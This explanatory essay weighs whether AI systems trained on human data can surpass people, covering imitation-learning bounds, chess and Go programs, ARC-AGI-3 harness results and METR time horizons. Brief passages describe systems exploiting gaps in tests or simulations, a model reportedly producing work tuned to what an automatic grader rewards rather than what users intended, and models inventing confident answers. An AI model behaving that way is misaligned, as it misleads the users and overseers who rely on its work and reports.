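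One error can also make others more likely. Suppose a system learns to steer from recordings of a driver who never leaves the middle of the lane. If the system drifts towards the kerb, it gets a view of the road that isn't in the recordings, and it has no example of how to get back.

In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell proved a limit on how much damage such errors can do. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, write it as

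J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

J is the expected total penalty over a task with T steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1. The expert is π* and the copy is π. In the situations the expert encounters, the copy chooses differently from the expert with probability ε. T is squared because the copy can go wrong at any of the T steps, and each mistake may spoil all the remaining steps.

With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the upper limit is 100 extra mistakes, so every step could go wrong. The actual number depends on the task. A copy whose first error ruined every later step would average about 37 bad steps out of 100, while one that recovered immediately after each error would average one.

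Ross and colleagues also give a formula that allows for recovery:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If an expert driver can always correct a mistake at a cost of 5, the limit falls from 100 extra mistakes to 5. If some mistakes are irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the limit is T²ε again.

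In this formula, ε is the error rate in the situations the copy gets itself into, so the copy needs examples of what to do there. Ross and colleagues collect these examples with a method called DAgger. The copy drives, an expert marks what they would have done at each moment, and the copy trains again on the enlarged set of examples. DAgger did better than earlier methods at steering in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros. But *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) shows that in the worst case, a copy that can consult the expert does no better than one that only has recordings.

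Some critics of language models similarly blame certain failures on the models' inability to change a word they have already written, according to *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024). But a model can write a correction, as a speaker can, and DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to stop and reconsider its earlier steps. The 37% figure applies only if the model never recovers from an error.

Both formulas limit how much worse than its teacher a copy can be. Neither prevents it from being better.

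### Averaging away individual mistakes

A copy can do better than its teachers if it learns from several people who make different mistakes. Suppose three players each find the right move 60% of the time, independently. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so a majority is right 64.8% of the time. With 101 such players, the figure is about 98%. Voting doesn't help if the players always make the same mistakes.

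Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when a model that imitates many people takes advantage of this. They began with a proof that plain imitation does not. If k experts are equally likely to have supplied each example, the model learns the average of their probabilities:

f(y|x) = (1/k) × [f₁(y|x) + … + f_k(y|x)]

where f_i(y|x) is the probability that expert i gives answer y to question x. The model's expected score is then the average of the experts' scores, which cannot be higher than the best of them. For example, a model that imitates players who find the right move 40%, 50% and 60% of the time will find it 50% of the time.

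The proof assumes that every expert is equally likely to answer each question. In practice, cardiologists write more about hearts than other people do, so a model trained on text gets more of its examples on each subject from people who know it. Zhang and colleagues accept that plain imitation might beat the best expert in that case, but leave the analysis to later work.

The paper analyses one way past the limit, which is to lower the model's temperature, a setting that controls how often it picks less likely answers. At temperature 1, the model gives each answer with the probability it learned from its training data. In the usual method, a temperature of τ replaces each probability p with p^(1/τ) and rescales the results so they add up to 1. As τ approaches zero, the model almost always gives the most likely answer.

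Suppose three players each choose the best move 60% of the time and otherwise make a blunder of their own. A model trained to imitate all three gives the best move a probability of 60% and each blunder about 13%. At temperature 1, it plays the best move 60% of the time, as the players do. At temperature 0.5, this rises to 87%, and near zero it is almost 100%. But if all three players preferred the same blunder, lowering the temperature would make the model play it more often.

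Low temperature can also combine different people's strengths. Imagine one player who is perfect in the opening but picks at random from ten moves in the endgame, and another with the opposite strengths. If half the positions are openings and half are endgames, each player finds the best move 55% of the time. A model that imitates the average of the two gives the best move a probability of 55% in both kinds of position, far more than any other move, so at a temperature near zero it would almost always play the best move.

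### A chess model that outplayed its teachers

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on games from the chess website Lichess. They trained separate models on games by players rated up to 1000, up to 1300 and up to 1500. Each model had 50 million parameters and learned to predict the next character in a written list of moves. It was never given a board or the rules. The team rated the models by having each play 300 games against three levels of Stockfish, a very strong chess program. A model lost if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

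At a temperature of 0.001, the model that had learned from players rated up to 1000 and the model that had learned from players rated up to 1300 both played at about 1500. By the standard rating formula, a player of that strength would score more than 90% against an opponent rated 1000. At temperature 1, neither model surpassed the players it had learned from, as the theory predicted.

Most of the improvement came from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning for the model trained on the weakest players by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder at a critical moment, and averaging over many players removes blunders they do not share.

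The model that learned from players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, these players' moves varied less than those of the weaker groups, so there was less individual error to average away. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 is like one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that the difference between 1500 and 2000 is more than random mistakes. Stronger players know things that weaker players don't, and averaging the weaker players' moves cannot supply knowledge that none of them has.

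The experiment shows that an imitator can beat everyone it learned from, but only at a modest level of play. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) reports that the average rating on Lichess was 1525. Zhang and colleagues warn that their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

Lowering the temperature also makes a model less humanlike. Even if it has learned how often people wrongly answer 388 to 17 × 24, it will almost never give that answer at a temperature near zero.

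### Predicting text and producing it

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, gives a different reason to doubt that learning from people caps ability. He argues that predicting what people write can require more intelligence than writing it.

His simplest example is a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the primes. Someone can write the line "8633, 89, 97" just by choosing two primes and multiplying them, but a reader who wants to predict what follows 8633 has to factor it, which is harder. For large enough primes, no known method on ordinary computers can factor the product in a reasonable time.

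Ordinary text contains less extreme cases of writing that is harder to predict than to produce. Scientists report results that they learned by running an experiment, while a model has to predict them from the description of the method. A writer may spend hours on a paragraph, but the model gets only one pass through its layers for each word. Predicting a person's mistakes also requires knowledge of the right answer and of how that person tends to go wrong. Yudkowsky compares such a model to an actress who plays a character's errors convincingly without being prone to them herself.

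Yudkowsky concludes that human intelligence is not the upper limit of the training task, and that a system that became good at it would probably not think as people do. He also calls it "naked mathematical truth" that the task is harder than being a human. Critics in the discussion of the essay objected that being a human is not a task with a fixed difficulty, and that people could do better at their own goals if they were more intelligent. One critic writes that Yudkowsky retreated in the comments to a weaker claim, that being human is not enough to solve the training task.

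The weaker claim is correct and removes one argument for a cap, but it doesn't show that training will take a model past human ability. Lists of factored numbers are so rare that learning to factor would hardly reduce a model's average penalty. A model of limited size lowers its average more by learning something more common, even though its penalty on those lists stays high. Some other text, such as a record of coin tosses, can't be predicted at any level of intelligence.

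### People's scores at next-word prediction

We can test part of this argument by asking people to do what language models do in training. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, built a website where 60 people read passages from the internet and guessed each token before seeing it. They made 18,530 guesses. The results were:

| Predictor | Correct guesses |
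|---|---|
| People | 29% |
| GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters | 56% |

A model with only 125 million parameters also beat every participant. Practice made little difference. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

Part of the gap may have arisen because people are not used to guessing fragments of words. When the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably, but this also excluded many rare names that models can predict and people can't.

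In training, a model has to give a probability for every token, not just guess the most likely one. People cannot do that for a vocabulary of about 50,000, so Shlegeris and colleagues showed 54 people two candidates, the real next token and one from the small model GPT-2, and asked how likely each was to be the real one. They used the answers to estimate people's perplexity, which is 2 to the power of the average surprisal. A perplexity of 16 means that a predictor is as uncertain as if choosing between 16 equally likely tokens. People did worse than the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters. This estimate is rougher than the guessing score because people could choose only from 11 fixed percentages, and some found the scoring confusing.

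Yet people wrote far more coherent text than GPT-2 did. A writer needs just one good continuation, whereas a predictor has to assign probabilities to all the plausible ones. The predictor also benefits from knowing how common different names, phrases and layouts are, which matters little to a writer.

The experiment supports Yudkowsky's distinction between the two tasks. It also shows that superhuman prediction can imply little about general ability, since models that wrote poorly already predicted text better than people. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* adds that a model can beat people at prediction and still plan badly, and that some of its lead may come from storing more general knowledge.

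### Learning Go without people

A developer can also avoid the cap by training a system on results instead of human examples. In 2017, DeepMind compared the two approaches directly in Go, a board game in which players place stones to surround territory. Its program AlphaGo Zero received the rules and no human games. It learned by playing against itself:

1. A neural network looks at the position, gives a probability p for each possible move and estimates the winner, v.
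2. A search uses these numbers to explore possible continuations. After 1,600 simulated lines of play, it gives new probabilities π, which usually favour stronger moves than p does.
3. The program chooses a move according to π and carries on until the game ends with a winner, z.
4. Training adjusts the network to bring p closer to π and v closer to z. The penalty is (z − v)² − Σ π log p, plus a small term that discourages large parameters.

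The second part of the penalty has the same form as the one a language model uses to learn from people. AlphaGo Zero therefore also learns by imitation, but it copies moves from its own search. As the network improves, the search improves too, so the network has better moves to copy.

For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design on human games from an online Go server. They then tested how well the networks could predict the moves and winners of professional games:

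| Network | Professional moves predicted | Error in predicting the winner (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games for 3 days | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Trained by self-play for 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Larger network, self-play for 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The network that had learned from people predicted people's moves better, and at first it also played better. But AlphaGo Zero, which learned by self-play, overtook it within 24 hours. After 36 hours it had also overtaken the version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0.

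AlphaGo Zero learned without any human examples, yet its first choice was the professional's move about half the time. Strong players will often agree however they learned, because a good move helps anyone who wants to win. Some of the similarity between how people and machines behave may therefore come from having the same goal and similar skill.

AlphaGo Zero discovered many corner sequences that professionals use, then came to prefer variations that nobody had known. It also learned in a different order from people, as it was slow to learn about ladders, which are long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early.

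A program that first learns from people can surpass them through further training on results. AlphaGo Master began by learning from human games, then improved by self-play and beat top professionals 60–0 in online games. The larger AlphaGo Zero beat Master by 89 games to 11, but Master also used hand-designed features, so the match does not isolate the effect of starting from human games.

A system can also reach a high level by imitation alone if its teacher is good enough. *Chessformer* (2026) cites work by Anian Ruoss and colleagues, who trained a network to copy the judgments of a strong chess program. The network reached grandmaster strength without searching ahead.

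### Programs that play like people

Superhuman chess programs are not very good at predicting human moves. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested whether weakening them would make them more humanlike. They ran 15 versions of Stockfish, each limited to looking a set number of moves ahead, on about 500,000 positions from players at each of nine levels.

Among versions of Stockfish, the strongest were the best at predicting the moves of players at almost every level, including fairly weak ones. Weakened versions make different mistakes from the ones people make. Leela is an open-source program based on DeepMind's AlphaZero, which applies AlphaGo Zero's method to chess and other games. Leela matched more human moves than Stockfish did, but any one version predicted all the players about equally well, so it did not resemble players of a particular strength.

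The team then built Maia, which uses the same kind of network as Leela but learns from human games and does not search ahead. They trained nine versions, each on games by players at a different rating level, from 1100 to 1900. Each version was most accurate at predicting players close to the level it had learned from, and Maia predicted human moves much better than Stockfish or Leela.

*Modeling the Centaur* (2024) studies teams of chess programs and is unrelated to the psychology model Centaur. It reports that Maia matches more than half of human moves. On average, a player has more than 30 legal moves to choose from. Maia also shows most, but not all, of the human biases the study looked for. For example, people tend to overlook backward moves, but Maia was no less likely than Leela to recommend them.

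Researchers have since improved Maia in several ways:

- **One model for all levels:** *Maia-2* (2024) takes both players' ratings as input and predicts people's moves, including most kinds of mistake, better than the original versions.
- **Accuracy:** *Matilda* (2026) describes Maia-3 as the most accurate predictor of human moves so far.
- **Individual players:** Early attempts to copy one person needed at least 5,000 of that person's games and improved accuracy by 4 to 5 percentage points. Maia4All needs only about 20 games.
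- **Instructions in words:** *UniMaia* (2026) lets a user steer the style of play with a written prompt.

Maia-2 is a working example of Yudkowsky's actress. *Playing Dumb* (2026) explains that the model has 11 skill settings, from below 1100 to at least 2000, and uses the same parameters for all of them. Changing the setting may change its prediction for the same position from a strong player's move to a beginner's mistake. Its mistakes at the lowest setting therefore don't show its full ability. A language model could similarly underperform by continuing a student's essay at the student's level, even though a different prompt would draw on more of its knowledge.

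Maia and AlphaGo Zero also show that similar networks can become good at playing like people or good at winning, depending on what their designers choose to reward in training. A difference between human brains and computers cannot explain the two systems' different results in chess and Go.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

If a machine goes beyond human knowledge, its ideas might be too alien for people to use. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero's network for chess concepts that might be new to people. They then taught these concepts to four top grandmasters, using positions that illustrated each one.

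All four grandmasters got better at solving such positions. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may have knowledge that people lack but can still learn. With only four participants, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the concepts rather than practice. AlphaZero may also have concepts that people couldn't learn, since the study tested only a selection.

Still, the result is evidence against a sharp division between human and machine thinking in chess. A player may never discover an idea in a lifetime of games, yet recognize its value after seeing examples. Part of AlphaZero's advantage may therefore be that it found more ideas by playing far more games than any person could.

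### Work without a clear winner

Silver and colleagues write that their method applies most directly to two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and both players can see the whole position. Go also suits a learning system because its rules determine exactly what position each move leads to and who has won, and the system can play another game almost immediately. Similar methods have worked in robotics and industrial control, where the rules are less exact but engineers can still measure whether a robot has reached its target or a machine has used less energy.

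Mathematics and programming are partly like games, because a computer can check a proof written in a formal language or run a program on test cases. But tests may miss errors, and a system that learns to pass them may exploit those gaps instead of solving the problem.

Legal strategies, novels and plans for research programmes are harder to score. Developers can ask people to choose the better of two answers. Good work is often easier to recognize than to produce, so this allows a system to do better than its judges could. But if the judges cannot tell which of two plans is better, their choices give the system no useful information about how to improve. They may also prefer the answer that sounds more convincing, and human ability then limits the system again, through its judges.

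Averaging also works less well on open-ended tasks. Votes for a chess move or a number are easy to count, but two good plans for the same project may share no sentences, and mixing them could produce a plan that makes no sense. Zhang and colleagues did find that lower temperatures helped language models answer questions about short passages, where the right answer was usually a few words from the text. Their theory assumes that a model faces the same kinds of situation in use as in training, and they say they would have to drop that assumption to extend the theory to reasoning that combines ideas in new ways.

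Slow feedback is another obstacle. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in its first three days. If each project took a month to produce a result, running 4.9 million of them one after another would take about 400,000 years. Developers can run projects in parallel or simulate them, but a simulated hospital or market is only as accurate as its builders could make it, and a system can learn to succeed by exploiting the simulation's errors.

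## The mixed abilities of current general-purpose systems

Researchers disagree about how a machine could master intellectual work beyond Go, and AlphaGo Zero's success at the game doesn't settle the question. Some expect that broad competence will require machines to learn and reason much as people do. Others expect it to come from general learning methods and more computing power. By late 2026, language models were capable enough for both predictions to be tested.

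### The case for human-like design

Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, reviewed how children learn and listed abilities that neural networks of the time mostly lacked:

- Infants expect objects to be solid and to go on existing when out of sight.
- Children understand that other people have goals and beliefs. A child who watches an expert play a new video game can infer which objects are good or bad from what the player seeks and avoids.
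- People build causal models, which let them explain an event and imagine what would have happened otherwise.
- They make new ideas by recombining parts of old ones, and they use what they learned on earlier tasks to learn the next one from a few examples.

"Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" gives the example of the Atari game Frostbite, in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between ice floes. DeepMind's game-playing network DQN practised each Atari game for about 924 hours, and the human tester practised for about two. The network still performed less than a tenth as well as the person at Frostbite.

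The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks need explicit symbols and rules. In 2025 he claimed that language models that write and run code support his view, because the code performs the symbolic operations. LeCun, who left Meta to start a company based on his own approach, wants systems to learn a model of the physical world from video and other sensory data, and to plan by predicting the result of each possible action. Neither man has changed his mind as language models have improved.

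Lake and colleagues wrote that their article had little bearing on AI that does not take people as its model, and they called such research perfectly reasonable. They also allowed that networks might learn the missing abilities instead of having designers build them in. Their practical argument was that people were still better than machines at many hard problems, so engineers could learn from how people solve them. This argument gets weaker each time machines solve one of those problems in some other way.

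### Sutton's bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued the opposite in a short 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers had tried to build human knowledge into their systems. This helped at first, but in each field, methods that made better use of growing computing power eventually performed better. Sutton identified two such methods, search and learning. He wanted researchers to build systems that can make discoveries, and to stop building in what people have already discovered.

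Language models look like a victory for this view, because their designers wrote no grammar or physics into them. Sutton himself disagrees. In a 2025 interview, he said that the models rely on a huge stock of human knowledge in the form of text, and he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, quotes his remark from the same interview that "Supervised learning is not something that happens in nature." (In supervised learning, a system compares its answers with correct ones and adjusts itself to reduce the difference.)

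The philosopher Rothschild thinks that brains may also learn by gradual correction. The correct answers do not have to come from a teacher. A language model gets them from the next word of a text, and AlphaGo Zero got them from its own search. A brain might likewise check its predictions against what happens next. If so, this kind of training could resemble human learning more than its critics assumed, even though nobody designed it to.

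In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published measurements of how well the company's successive models predicted text after only their initial training. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, despite being almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from reinforcement learning and other later training, and from letting models reason at length before they answer. Prediction began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

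These measurements may be unreliable, because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens during the period and had little text to test on. But if they are roughly right, the models became much more capable during those years without becoming much better at predicting what people write. This fits Sutton's emphasis on search and on learning from results.

### Research mathematics

FrontierMath is a set of difficult problems that mathematicians wrote for the research organization Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. Each problem has a definite answer that a computer can check. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a score of 98% for GPT-6 Astra.

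Very few people could match that score, since the problems come from many specialities. A language model can combine knowledge from all of them because it has read far more mathematics than anyone could. But the test accepts a final answer without a proof, so a model can sometimes get credit for a good guess or an argument with a gap.

Astra does not lead in everything. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee breaks down Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Astra scored a record 170 on mathematics, but its 164 on software engineering was below the 167 scored by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

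### Learning an unfamiliar game

The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 is closer to what Lake and colleagues had in mind, because it measures how quickly a system learns something new. The player enters a simple two-dimensional game without instructions and has to explore, work out the rules, discover the goal and plan how to reach it. The games need no language or specialist knowledge, and people have solved all of them.

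The score is not the percentage of games solved. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula for each level:

score = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

A system that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more. The Decoder describes the baseline as the second-best of ten first-time players, while ARC Prize, which runs the test, describes it in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the median of the players who finished a level.

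An ordinary person would therefore not score 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

When the test appeared in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. Six months later, ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses, the software that passes information between a model and a game. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarizes the history when it gets too long.

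| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with its reasoning setting turned off in the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. The difference seems to come from memory. OpenAI had studied the problem two months earlier with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again before each move. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. Keeping the reasoning and summarizing old material raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the text it wrote to a sixth.

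The Standard score probably understates how well Astra can reason about a game, because a person who forgot their thoughts after every move would also play badly. But people manage their own memories, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. The most widely repeated comparison, between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, was wrong on either view because the two scores came from different harnesses, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out.

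Some harnesses make a test unfair. In an experiment at Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game with a hand-built harness, but 0% on a game the harness was not built for. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the benchmark's co-founder François Chollet rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but accepts general settings that every customer can use. The makers of the software toolkit Strands Agents claim that their harness raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%, which suggests that a lack of memory holds back other companies' models as well as OpenAI's.

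### Did Astra need human-like methods?

With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games. DQN, by comparison, had needed hundreds of times as much practice as a person. It also started each Atari game knowing nothing, whereas Astra, like a human player, could draw on a great deal of earlier learning.

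The way Astra played supports part of Lake's argument. In its notes, Astra reduced each game to objects, rules and plans, in a compact notation of its own. One plan was "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where the first number in each step identified a moving part by its colour. In another set-up, where ARC Prize let it run code, Astra wrote programs for the games. For a maze with guards, it wrote a route finder, added rules for combat, modelled the guards' patrols and checked its predictions against what happened.

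These are causal models made from reusable parts, and some are explicit symbols of the kind Marcus wants. So Lake and Marcus seem to have been right that such models help. But, as Sutton would have expected, no designer had to build them into the network. The notes do not prove that Astra chose its moves by the method it wrote down, since a model's written reasoning can include steps it did not use.

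The result is less of a problem for LeCun. The games always respond in the same way to the same action, and each has a fixed goal. ARC Prize says the games do not represent the complexity of the real world, and that Astra's score is not proof of AGI. A system could master the games and still be poor at predicting what happens when somebody pulls a tablecloth from under a set of plates.

### Longer tasks

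Another way to compare models with people is by the length of the tasks they can complete. The evaluation organization METR introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its researchers timed skilled people on software and reasoning tasks, gave the same tasks to models, and recorded how a model's success rate fell as tasks got longer. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing, not how long the model takes.

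The curve that METR fits to a model's results is equivalent to

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, quotes METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These two points give b ≈ 0.8. The curve then implies success on about 27% of eight-hour tasks. For 99% success, the tasks would have to be about half a minute long, although this is an extrapolation and METR's data say little about such high reliability.

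The required reliability therefore matters as much as the task length. A model that succeeds half the time can save a lot of work if somebody checks every result, but 80% may be too low if nobody does. METR's post of the same title (2025) adds that models often have the skill for each step of a task but struggle to string many together.

Horizons have grown quickly since then. In early 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about 4 hours, and METR put its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more. METR warned that its tasks were then too short to measure longer horizons reliably. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's January 2026 revision, estimates that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of companies' computing budgets, because companies will no longer be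 able to increase that share as fast.

Models do much worse on the everyday work of AI companies than benchmark scores suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam used data that OpenAI and Google released in autumn 2026 on their employees' use of AI. He estimates that models can handle tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% success. Forecasts based on benchmark scores gave roughly 6 hours for Google and 9 hours for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times as long.

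Part of that gap comes from how people measure time. METR's task lengths are for a generally skilled programmer, and an expert who already knows the project could be up to ten times faster. If a benchmark task takes the programmer 6 hours, the expert might need only 36 minutes. That would still leave a roughly fourfold gap at Google. Real tasks may also be ambiguous or impossible. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure for this, so the 16 minutes is his own estimate, which is higher than the company's. He calls the charts wrong but accepts that they may measure benchmark performance correctly. It would be more accurate to say that success on well-defined tasks overstates how well the systems do on messy ones.

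### Work that requires judgement

METR's newer tests also suggest that models' abilities are mixed. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, describes these abilities as improving fast and getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two of the new tasks. In one, models designed tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

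The models are getting better even at designing tests. METR rated the newest ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", whereas models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". The bar may be fairly low, since a design can apparently be above it and still be of no use to METR.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a more direct comparison, in which Epoch gave six models tasks from its own work. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on its Capabilities Index.

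Some of the difficulty may lie in understanding what other people want, one of the abilities on Lake's list. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often fails to understand what its user is asking for. He also finds it good at producing work that an automatic grader would mark highly, which may not be what the user intended. This is one blogger's impression of a new model, backed by mostly negative comments from other users. But the combination is unusual in a person, since we would expect somebody who can solve research problems in mathematics to understand a simple request from a colleague.

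### Errors people would not make

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Tom McCoy and colleagues predicted some of these failures from the way language models learn. A model trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant.

In one test, GPT-4 had to decode messages written in a simple cipher that moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of two, "cat" becomes "ecv". Decoding is equally easy whatever the message is, but GPT-4 got 51% of messages right when they were likely sentences and 13% when they were unlikely ones.

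For example, suppose the coded letters favour the true message over a similar sentence by 20 to 1, but the similar sentence is 100 times as common in ordinary text. A model that combines the two kinds of evidence will favour the wrong sentence by 5 to 1. People do something similar when they overlook a misprint, but a careful person decoding one letter at a time would not replace the message with a more common one.

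Training models to reason reduced the effect but did not remove it. In 2024, McCoy and colleagues repeated the tests on OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. It decoded 92% of the most likely messages and 47% of the least likely.

Reasoning models have other weaknesses that people lack. In 2025, Meghana Rajeev and colleagues added irrelevant sentences to mathematics problems and found that one of them, a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer. Irrelevant numbers in a problem can also lead people to make mistakes, but few people would be misled by a remark like this one.

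A model can fail a test because of the test's design rather than a limit in its own abilities. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper from Apple, reported that reasoning models failed completely on large versions of puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs. Giving the models the solution method did not help. But a ten-disc puzzle takes 1,023 moves, and somebody with a 0.1% chance of a slip on each move would finish without an error only 36% of the time. Critics also found that another of the puzzles had no solution at the larger sizes, so the models could not have passed.

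The models in these experiments are now old, but present systems still make some odd mistakes about what they know. A person who has never heard of something will usually admit it, while a language model may invent a confident answer. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that Google's model had the best result on AA-Omniscience, a test that rewards correct recall and penalizes invented facts, with a score of 54 on a scale from −100 to +100.

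### A child's data and a model's

Rothschild lists the amount of training data among the main differences between AI systems and people. Meta trained Llama 3.1, the model behind Centaur, on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. This is 28,000 to 370,000 times the 30 million to 400 million words that a person takes in by age 20. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need more than 80,000 years to read the training text.

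A model does not need trillions of words to learn grammar. Since 2023, researchers have competed in the BabyLM Challenge to train the best model on at most 100 million words, about as many as a child might hear before adolescence. In the first year, the winning models did better on the challenge's language tests than models trained on trillions of words. The tests mostly covered grammar and simple comprehension, so the extra text probably matters more for factual knowledge and difficult reasoning.

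LeCun objects that children also learn from their senses. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second. This comes to

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10^14 bytes

At about four bytes per token, Llama's training text is 6 × 10^13 bytes, which by this count is half as much data as a child receives. But most of what reaches the eyes is repetitive, since a room looks much the same from one second to the next. Children born blind also learn to speak and reason well, so sight cannot be the main reason that people need so few words. The evolved structure of a child's brain may be part of the explanation.

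The difference in data has not kept AI systems from reaching high ability so far, because companies can collect more text than any person could read. It would matter in fields where little data exists, such as a rare disease or a new branch of science. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that heavy training can itself produce a fast learner, at least within a single game.

### Learning after deployment

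Astra loses most of what it learns in a game once the game ends. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed once its developer releases it, so it can use new information only while that information is in its input. This is why GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues. A new employee gets steadily better at a project over a month. A model can keep notes on the same work, but it has to reread them each time, and many skills are hard to write down.

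Developers can train a model further on data from its use, but a network that learns something new may lose what it learned before. Psychologists have known about this problem, which they call catastrophic forgetting, since the 1980s. Learning from millions of customers would also raise privacy questions, and someone could deliberately teach the model something false.

In the harness experiments, Astra solved nearly every game when its notes were well managed, so a system can learn a lot without changing its parameters. But each game is short compared with a job. No one has yet shown that such a method can give a model the equivalent of years of experience in one workplace, and Sutton regards this inability to learn from experience as a basic flaw.

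### Missing ability or missing training

A weakness in a current model might reflect a limit of its design, or only what its developers chose to train. Reinforcement learning works best on answers that a computer can check, so we would expect present training methods to produce models that score highly in mathematics but have weak judgement, whether or not good judgement requires human-like thinking.

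A sudden improvement is just as hard to interpret. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, up from the previous record of 7.8%. ARC Prize attributed the gain to better logical reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that Anthropic may also have trained the model on similar puzzles, since the format was public by then. Anthropic has not explained the gain.

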